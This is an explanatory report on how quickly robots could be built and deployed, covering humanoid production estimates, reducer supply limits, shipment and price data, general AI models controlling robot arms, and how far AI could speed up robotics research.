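A milking robot works in a narrow stall that the cow enters to eat. It identifies her by a tag on her collar, looks up where her teats were last time, finds their exact position with a laser or a camera, and fits the cups one by one. If she kicks them off, it tries again or alerts the farmer. Robots could therefore handle an unpredictable animal 28 years before driverless taxis, in a stall built for the purpose. Driverless cars reached the public without such a controlled space, but they didn't have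 to handle anything. A household robot that loads a dishwasher has to handle objects in a room that wasn't built for it. So 13 years from a convincing demonstration to paid service without a helper in the room looks too long for robots that only carry or clean, and could easily be too short for those that need to use their hands.

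## How fast robots could be built

A trained network can be copied to robots much faster than the robots can be built. Suppose a network that could load any dishwasher had 14 billion parameters, like NVIDIA's DreamZero, and each took up two bytes. The file would be 28 gigabytes. A robot with a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could download it in about four minutes, and thousands of robots could do so at once. ChatGPT was able to reach an estimated 100 million users about two months after its launch because people already had the computers and phones they needed. Hardly anyone has a robot with two good arms. Each new one needs motors, gears, sensors and a place on a production line, and later spare parts and someone to fit them.

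Software AI has physical limits too, because every copy needs a chip and the chips need power. At 1.2 kilowatts each, 100,000 data-centre chips draw 120 megawatts before cooling. Yang (2026), in *AI智能体重构产业逻辑 头部企业投入升级*, reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent invested far less in 2025 than it had planned, mainly because it couldn't get enough graphics processors. But one chip can serve many users in turn, wherever they are, whereas a robot has to be on site.

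### Five kinds of robot

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world could build if they suddenly became able to do most manual work. It covers five body types, assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the factories, and mostly leaves out robots that build other robots.

| Body type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Main demand |
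|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and publicity |
| Quadrupeds (four legs) | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection and security |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuum cleaners |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | Varied, with a recent military surge |

Extending the humanoid trend gives about 75 million robots in 2031, not far below the number of cars the world makes in a year. Denain and Rivière think the trend is probably anomalous, because it starts from a tiny base and few buyers want a humanoid for productive work.

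They trust the quadruped trend more, though its absolute numbers look doubtful. They estimate that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree has about 40% of the quadruped market, which implies about 32,000 robots in 2025 alone. But China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) cites a company prospectus that gives 33,294 quadrupeds for 2023 to 2025 combined. Their estimate of either the total market or Unitree's share is probably too high.

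### What happened when demand jumped

Denain and Rivière estimated how much a rush of orders could speed up production by looking at products for which demand had suddenly surged. For each product, they compared yearly growth in production before and after the surge.

| Product | Growth before | Growth after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× a year | 2.8× | 2.2 |
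| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, from the cases they consider most comparable, which excludes the fastest (rubber) and the slowest (drones). Quadruped production doubles every 10 months, so it grows 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 and by 2.2 gives annual growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold, so production would double every five to seven months.

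For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose the surge starts at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 a year and output is doubling every nine months. Three years of faster growth would then bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year. American tank production is the closest comparison, because it was already growing about as fast before its own surge. If humanoid production then grew at the tanks' wartime rate, it would reach about 18 million a year.

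Wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, but no government is likely to do the same for robots. Even with those powers, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry. However, a robot that could replace most manual workers might attract more money than any of these products did.

### Factories and gears

Building a new factory delays the start of production. Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is achievable in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing American car plant in six to ten months.

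Their estimate of factory space starts from Agility's RoboFab in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it could really make 6,000, so making 10 million a year would take about 110 million square feet. They expect 40,000 people to build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

The staffing estimate looks low. RoboFab plans to have 500 employees, and at the same number of employees per square foot, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière expect larger plants to need fewer people for their size, but that would have to cut the number more than sixfold to match the estimate. But the world's car industry employs several million people, so hiring even 800,000 is probably feasible.

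Parts could be. To find out which would run short first, Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output of each component by the number in one robot. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A basic humanoid needs six of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million a year:

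3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

Cycloidal reducers, at four per robot, set the same limit. There would be enough strain wave reducers for a million humanoids, enough torque sensors and precise position sensors for 1.25 million, and enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million.

All these ceilings assume that nobody else buys the parts. Industrial arms have about six joints each, so the 570,000 made in 2025 probably used more than 3 million reducers. But some of the supply figures may be too low, because public data are scarce. A humanoid with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more, so the robots best suited to housework may also be the hardest to build in large numbers.

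The financial analysts cited in *Physical AI* name different bottlenecks from Epoch's: roller screws, tactile sensors, and sensors that measure force and twist in all directions. Tactile sensors matter mostly for dexterous hands, which Epoch's basic humanoid doesn't have, so the two lists may be for different robots.

More reducers should be available by 2030. Making them requires micrometre tolerances, but not the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think a reasonable minimum is for output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and that a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold.

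Their final estimate assumes the same surge at the end of 2027 and allows for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of parts. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The comparison with wartime industries gave 10 to 30 million, so the practical obstacles reduce the estimate a good deal but still allow very fast growth.

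### The latest shipments

Companies shipped over 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Shipments for the first nine months of 2026 totalled more than 38,000.

Nobody has audited the global figures, and counts differ. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 humanoids and IDC nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The most reliable figures cover only one company, Unitree, which had to publish its sales before listing its shares. It sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, nearly all of them in 2025.

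The third-quarter growth was also uneven. Counterpoint's market shares imply that AgiBot and Unitree, the two largest manufacturers, together shipped about 8,800 humanoids, only about 5% more than their quarterly average in the first half. UBTECH, another Chinese company, accounted for more than half of the industry's increase. Its shipments rose from roughly 500 a quarter to 3,200, helped by a new series of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions.

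### How much cheaper humanoids have become

Unitree's average price for a humanoid fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 (about $23,000), according to Hindustan Times. But the mix of models changed over that period. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026) reports that Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all full-size H1s. The smaller G1 came out in 2024, when the company sold 410 humanoids at an average of 260,700 yuan.

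Production costs fell much less. China Securities Journal's *宇树科技 IPO路演* (2026) gives Unitree's gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after the cost of making the robot, as 87.67% in 2023 and 63.18% in 2025. The cost per robot was therefore

593,400 × (1 − 0.8767) ≈ 73,000 yuan in 2023

166,400 × (1 − 0.6318) ≈ 61,000 yuan in 2025

That is a fall of about 16%, even though the typical robot had become smaller. Nearly all of the price cut came out of Unitree's profit on each robot. To cut its average price by another 72% without selling below cost, the company would have to find cheaper ways to make its robots or sell even smaller ones. It has already started selling smaller ones. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* (2026) lists the compact R1 Air from 29,900 yuan, or about $4,300, compared with 85,000 yuan for the G1.

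### From 64,000 a year to a million

Shipments of 16,000 in a quarter amount to 64,000 a year. To reach a million a year, production has to grow 15.6-fold, or just under four doublings. Epoch's trend for humanoids, one doubling every six months, is a fast case. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts slower growth of nearly 95% a year, or one doubling every 12.5 months.

If output grows exponentially, the total number of robots built by the time production reaches R a year is about

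R × D / ln 2

where D is the doubling time in years.

| | Doubling every 6 months | Growing 95% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Production reaches a million a year | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2030 |
| Humanoids built by then | About 720,000 | About 1.5 million |

In the fast case, robot production would in early 2028 pass 500,000 a year, the limit set by today's supply of reducers. By that autumn, it would need all the reducers of the scarcest types, even if suppliers had doubled their output. In the slower case, suppliers would have two more years to expand.

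Recent growth is a little slower than the fast case. Counterpoint expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, about three times the 2025 total, which means doubling about every seven months. Professional forecasts are closer to the slow case. According to Global Times' *China's robotics startup AgiBot completes new round of funding* (2026), IDC now expects more than 750,000 shipments by 2030, up from the 510,000 it forecast in April. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, is much more optimistic and expects China to make over 20 million robots a year within five to ten years.

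Even a million humanoids a year would be few compared with the number of workers. If two robots do the work of one person, as JPMorgan estimates, the 1.5 million robots in the slower case would replace 750,000 people. American factories alone employ nearly 13 million people, and billions do physical work worldwide, according to Denain and Rivière.

Robots also wear out, so the largest fleet a steady output can maintain is the number built each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. If robots last five years, building a million a year could sustain a fleet of 5 million. A fleet of a billion would take 200 million new robots a year, roughly twice the world's output of motor vehicles. Getting from a million a year to that rate would take nearly eight doublings, or about four years in the fast case and eight in the slower one. It would probably take longer, because building that many robots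 would also need 400 times as many planetary reducers as the world makes now.

### Parts from China

Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures reported in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). They also have a strong position in parts. Denain and Rivière describe Chinese reducer manufacturers that invest aggressively and accept lower profits than their established Japanese competitors. Suppliers, robot manufacturers and customers are often in the same industrial areas, so they can test and change a part quickly. Unitree makes its own motors, reducers, controllers and laser sensors, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

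China's lead is less secure in some components. At the end of 2025, only two Chinese companies were mass-producing strain wave reducers for humanoids, according to a consultancy. Its finding is cited in the draft prospectus of one of the two companies, published by Hong Kong's stock exchange (HKEX, 2026).

Trade limits imposed by either China or other countries could slow robot production outside China. China makes around nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which most compact, powerful electric motors need. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for some of them, and Elon Musk told investors that month that the requirement was affecting production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid. *Physical AI* notes that robots have no standard parts list, so a manufacturer that loses a supplier may have to redesign a joint before it can use another supplier's part. If the replacement has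 to come from a new Western factory, the delay could easily exceed two years.

American tariffs could also restrict trade, and Unitree warned investors about this risk to its overseas sales, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). But Yicai Global reports that comparable foreign humanoids cost between $30,000 and more than $130,000, while Unitree's G1 starts at about $12,000. A tariff would have to be about 150% to raise the G1's price to $30,000. A smaller tariff would mainly make robots more expensive for American laboratories and businesses, and tariffs on parts would also raise American manufacturers' costs.

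### When production would hold robots back

Production limits the number of robots in use when customers want more robots than factories can make, even at prices that cover the cost of making them. Waiting lists would then grow, and prices would rise or at least stop falling. Manufacturers of reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, would have sold their output well in advance.

Manufacturing capacity doesn't appear to be limiting humanoid sales in 2026. Shipments are about an eighth of what the supply of reducers would allow, and more than 140 Chinese companies make humanoids. Unitree planned to spend about 85% of the 4.2 billion yuan from its share sale on research into AI models and robot bodies, and the rest on a factory. A company that was turning away customers would probably have put more into the factory. RoboFab is an even clearer case, with a target of 10,000 robots a year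 and an output that Denain and Rivière put at 150 to 500.

Buyers have little reason to order thousands of robots that can't yet do enough useful work. Most of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection, and Counterpoint's Ethan Qi says factory and warehouse uses are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Demand wouldn't rise because of a new gearbox plant, but it might rise within months if an AI model enabled robots to do a common manual job reliably. Production would then become the main constraint.

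How much that constraint would add to the deployment lag depends on when the model arrives. If it arrived at the end of 2027, the industry would be making perhaps 200,000 humanoids a year, and large-scale use would still be about three years away even if everything went well. If it arrived in 2035, sales to theme parks and universities might already have paid for many of the factories and reducer lines needed. But those customers may stop buying before then. Suppliers would then have little reason to expand, and the wait for factories and parts would come after the model arrived.

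## Whether AI in data centres will speed robotics up

How soon roboticists can build such a model may depend on how much help they get from software AI. It could control robots itself, write their programs and training rewards, build simulators, design hardware or run the research. The evidence on control, programming and research is fairly good, but there is very little on hardware design.

### A general model at the controls

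OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model, in September 2026. Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI employee, connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds the results were astonishingly good, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Earlier general models mostly sent high-level instructions to a smaller network that controlled the robot, but Astra can choose the gripper's positions itself.

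Two months earlier, general models were bad at this. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on kitchen tasks with a simulated arm, and the best succeeded 5.5% of the time. Understanding Robots compares this with 86% for a specialised robot model. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, then tested how often a robot could put a block in a bowl. The success rate rose from 5% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra.

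NVIDIA researchers tested Astra on RoboLab-120, the simulated tasks on which π0.5 succeeded 28.0% of the time. Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time without fine-tuning on robot data, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). But each success cost about $36, more than an hour's pay for a $30-an-hour worker. A simpler set-up succeeded 66.3% of the time at about $2 per success, though each decision took 18.6 seconds on average.

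Astra's results on real robots depend heavily on the task. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on eight robot set-ups, with no demonstrations to learn from. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) sorted 16 household tasks by the kind of contact they require and gave Astra three tries at each, both on real arms and in matching simulations.

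| What the task requires | Example | Success on real arms | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping in the right place and lining things up | Hanging a hat | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Also controlling force while keeping the same contact | Wiping a whiteboard | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Also letting go and making contact again, with the right force | Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The bottom row covers only four tasks and 12 real attempts, so the true success rate could be as high as 22%. The decline from row to row is still steep enough to be informative. Brooks argued that dexterity depends mostly on force, and Astra's results fit his argument better than its painting does.

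Astra is also slow. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run deliberating, and a single manipulation trial took over an hour. A simulation can pause while Astra deliberates, and giving it up to ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success on one benchmark. But real robots overheat, and a fault in an overheated torso ended both attempts to collect flowers. One robot hand reached 62°C after its finger joints stalled. To balance a legged robot by commanding its motors directly, a model would have to respond about 83 times a second. Berman and colleagues put current models at 0.2 to 0.4 responses a second, even without extended reasoning.

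Engineers can recover some of that time without a new model. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes how Robocurve let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. When the task was to stand three bottles upright, successes rose from 5 in 10 attempts to 10 in 10, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

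Having Astra supervise a faster model, such as π0.5, can also save time. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a system in which π0.5 proposes movements and Astra accepts or replaces them. About 86% of the control steps came from π0.5. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a similar experiment in which π0.5 alone succeeded 6.9% of the time, Astra alone 15.6% and the two together 25.8%. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that robots will still need small specialised models that run on board without a network connection.

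General models are improving quickly, at least in simulation. On a humanoid benchmark that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, scored 71.0, which cut the shortfall from a full score by almost half. However, two models on one test are too few to show a trend, and the points came mostly from tasks that need little grasping. None of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they put only five dishes in the rack.

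OpenAI has disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. It says general models turned out to apply directly to robots. It was also cutting costs, so the reorganisation is only modest evidence that it considers robotics nearly solved. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wants to show a humanoid in public in 2027.

### Programming a robot dog

Astra had to choose each movement as the robot worked. An AI that writes a program can instead think beforehand, and the program then runs as fast as the robot needs.

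In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Each had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, but only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

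Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, so it discarded the easiest method and eventually got a hint from the organisers. Claude's team once told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. With only one team in each condition, the experiment can't separate Claude's contribution from differences between the teams.

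In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, approved commands and let the model move on to each new task. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 averaged 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

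Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. People driving the robot by hand had managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and correct the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a working program, so the robot was physically capable of the task. Opus 4.7 did the software work about 19 times faster than the team with Claude, but its handling of the ball hadn't improved nearly as much.

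AI can also write the reward that scores a robot's behaviour during training. Berman and colleagues gave several models four hours and a graphics processor to train controllers for a simulated robot dog and humanoid. The models chose the reward, the network and the training environment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview consistently trained the best controllers, but no model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. On simpler problems, nearly all the models did better by writing a control program directly than by training one.

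### Learning during use

A robot could also learn from its own successes and mistakes while it works. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ROBO-COP, a system built to do this. As in Pigey, a general AI model directs π0.5 and some scripted movements. It also keeps notes on what worked.

After each attempt, AI models split the recording into skills and keep the parts that succeeded. If the robot grasps a cup properly and then drops it, the grasp still becomes a training example. Once the examples cover a skill that keeps failing, ROBO-COP retrains π0.5 and tries the new version on real jobs, keeping the old one as a backup. It adopts the new version only if the skill has improved and overall success hasn't dropped. It then marks old notes, such as "don't use π0.5 for grasping", as unverified, because the new version may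 no longer have that weakness.

The system practised ten simulated tasks 100 times each. Retraining produced 12 new versions, and checks rejected 5 of them. The system then succeeded in 73.8% of new trials, compared with 64.8% without retraining and 65.8% with retraining on a fixed schedule and no checks.

On three real tasks, ROBO-COP raised the average success rate from 38.3% to 50.0%. The whole gain came from one task, in which a robot had to move a pot's lid to a towel and its contents to a plate. ROBO-COP succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, compared with 7 for the system without retraining. Chance would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. On another task ROBO-COP rejected the retrained network, and on the third it never retrained. When Zhang and colleagues forced it to retrain on the third task, its success rate halved to 20%.

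ROBO-COP can learn only skills that its policy or scripts can already at least partly perform, and a person has to reset the real scene between attempts. It therefore improves only a little, and it is too early to expect a robot to teach itself an unfamiliar trade.

### Coding agents with real arms

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a person to reset the scene between attempts. They gave each coding agent (an AI that writes and runs programs) its own two-armed robot. With some human feedback, the agents first wrote programs to put the objects back and to judge from camera images whether an attempt had worked. The agents could then change the training code, run the robot, study the results and try again without human help. Agents working in parallel copied one another's best ideas.

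The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate, but they allowed eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeds on 44% of them would reach the same rate. For the pins, they also required 50 successes in a row.

All three AI agents tested solved the block task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot because friction and the robot's own behaviour varied from trial to trial. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed for the real block task from about five hours to two, and for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The amount of AI computing needed rose much faster than the time fell.

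There is no similar experiment for hardware design. Anthropic pointed out that controlling existing hardware differs from designing and building new hardware, and neither of its robot-dog experiments tested designing or building. Some recent hardware gains came from other industries. Reflex's chief executive told Hindustan Times that consumer drones created a market for smaller, stronger motors and that electric cars led to better batteries.

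### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose AI speeds up a share f of a project's duration by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so the whole project is faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A two-year robot project might spend one year on programming, design and analysis and one year on physical trials and wear tests. If AI does the programming, design and analysis ten times faster, f is one half and s is 10. The project then takes 13.2 months, which is only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the trials and tests would still take a year.

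| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 75% | 3.1× | 3.9× | 4× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |

For driving's time horizon to double as often as software's, driving research would have to go about five times faster. If AI made the work it helps with ten times faster, it would have to help with 89% of all the work. Even if the work it helps with took no time at all, it would have to help with 80%. Software's time horizon would also have to keep doubling at its present rate, although AI is helping with software research too.

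Some of the remaining time is very hard to shorten. A test rig that bends a cable twice a second takes 116 days to reach the 20 million bends Reflex wants, and bending it much faster could heat the cable and spoil the test. Better software wouldn't have shortened the nine months between Waymo's two California approvals, and it would do little to shorten the months builders need to put up a factory.

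### Raising the share

Optimists can reply that f isn't fixed. If simulators replace physical trials, more of the project happens in a data centre. If a hundred robots run the remaining trials at the same time, those trials will be finished sooner too.

Running trials in parallel greatly speeds up collecting evidence. At 200 actions an hour, the 30,000 successes needed to show 99.99% reliability would take one robot 150 hours and 100 robots an hour and a half. It helps less with finding out what to try next. Eight robots made ENPIRE's block task 2.5 times faster. With s at 8, the formula gives an f of about 0.69, so on this rough calculation an unlimited number of robots would make the task only about 3.2 times faster. Wear tests get no faster, because a second rig can only test another cable.

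The evidence on simulation is mixed. Yu and colleagues found the same number of successes on real and simulated arms in 10 of 16 tasks, and a difference of one success in the others. That suggests researchers could do much of Astra's testing in a simulator. But three tries per task are too few to detect moderate differences. The team also had to measure the real objects and match how they responded to contact to build the simulations. Two of ENPIRE's three agents found a solution in a simulator that didn't carry over to the real robot. A simulator also won't show that a cable wears out unless somebody has already measured how it wears.

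AI may make simulators less work to build. *Understanding Robots* predicts that roboticists will use Astra to generate simulated environments and training data, but does not yet include a measurement of how much time this saves.

### What automated AI research would add

OpenAI's agents can already do many of the company's shorter research tasks. Robotics researchers also write training code and analyse logs, so AI can probably speed up that part of their work. But OpenAI's success rates don't measure how much sooner whole projects finish, and its tasks don't involve the physical delays of robotics work, such as waiting for a motor to cool.

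In ENPIRE, though, the robots often stood idle while the AI agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. With a faster model, the same robots would have finished the research sooner. Faster AI could therefore help a good deal in a laboratory that has already automated its resets.

General models that improve for reasons unrelated to robotics could have a larger effect. Ilie and colleagues say that Claude's progress with the robot dog didn't come from a concerted effort to improve its robotics skills. If automated research produces better general models, roboticists can use them without first collecting years of robot data. Astra's jump from 5% to 95% on the block task is the best evidence for this, and a good reason not to extrapolate slow past progress to all robot skills. This evidence applies more to choosing and placing objects than to tasks like unscrewing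 a bottle cap.

Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs a robotics company, points out that companies like his also have experience from robots working in real places, which AI laboratories may lack. Automated research can make better use of the records from those robots, but someone still has to deploy robots to produce them.

### Robots that build robots

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. He told Hindustan Times that once robots can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks. Pigey's results support the claim that existing AI can do the chaining. It is much less certain that robots can perform the acts reliably, because assembling a robot involves screws, connectors and cables, and unscrewing a nut was one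 of the tasks that Astra failed every time.

Robots that could do all of this work would remove one limit on production that Epoch's estimates mostly left in place. Suppose that making a robot, including its parts, takes L hours of human work, and that each robot does the equivalent of H hours a year. If the whole fleet makes more robots, and nothing but labour is scarce, it doubles every

(L / H) × ln 2

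years. With L at 1,000 and H at 3,000, both guesses, that is under three months.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, called this kind of growth an "industrial explosion" in 2025. They expect it to begin with AI directing human workers in existing factories, so it could start while robots were still clumsy. Robots would take over the physical work later. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, superintelligent AI designs robots in 2028 and a company converts car factories to build them, with output heading for a million robots a month. That is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière consider plausible even by the end of 2030.

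The three-month doubling time accounts only for labour. Even the fastest factory construction takes longer than that, and each doubling requires more gearboxes, magnets and machine tools. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, or 100 hours per robot, making a million robots a year would take only about 50,000 full-time workers. Materials, factory construction and the quality of the robots' work are therefore more likely than a shortage of human workers to limit how fast the fleet grows.

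### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the slow view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, which they expect to take decades in many fields. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and working methods. In dangerous work, companies also have to learn slowly from experience because each mistake may hurt someone, which is consistent with Waymo's record.

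Their argument is stronger for adoption than for skill. Astra got better at putting blocks in bowls without anyone reorganising a factory. A similar jump in dexterity could come just as suddenly, and it would immediately shorten the capability lag. But a company that wanted to sell the robot to families would still have to test its cables, show that it rarely hurts anyone and build it in large numbers, and AI can speed up only parts of that work.
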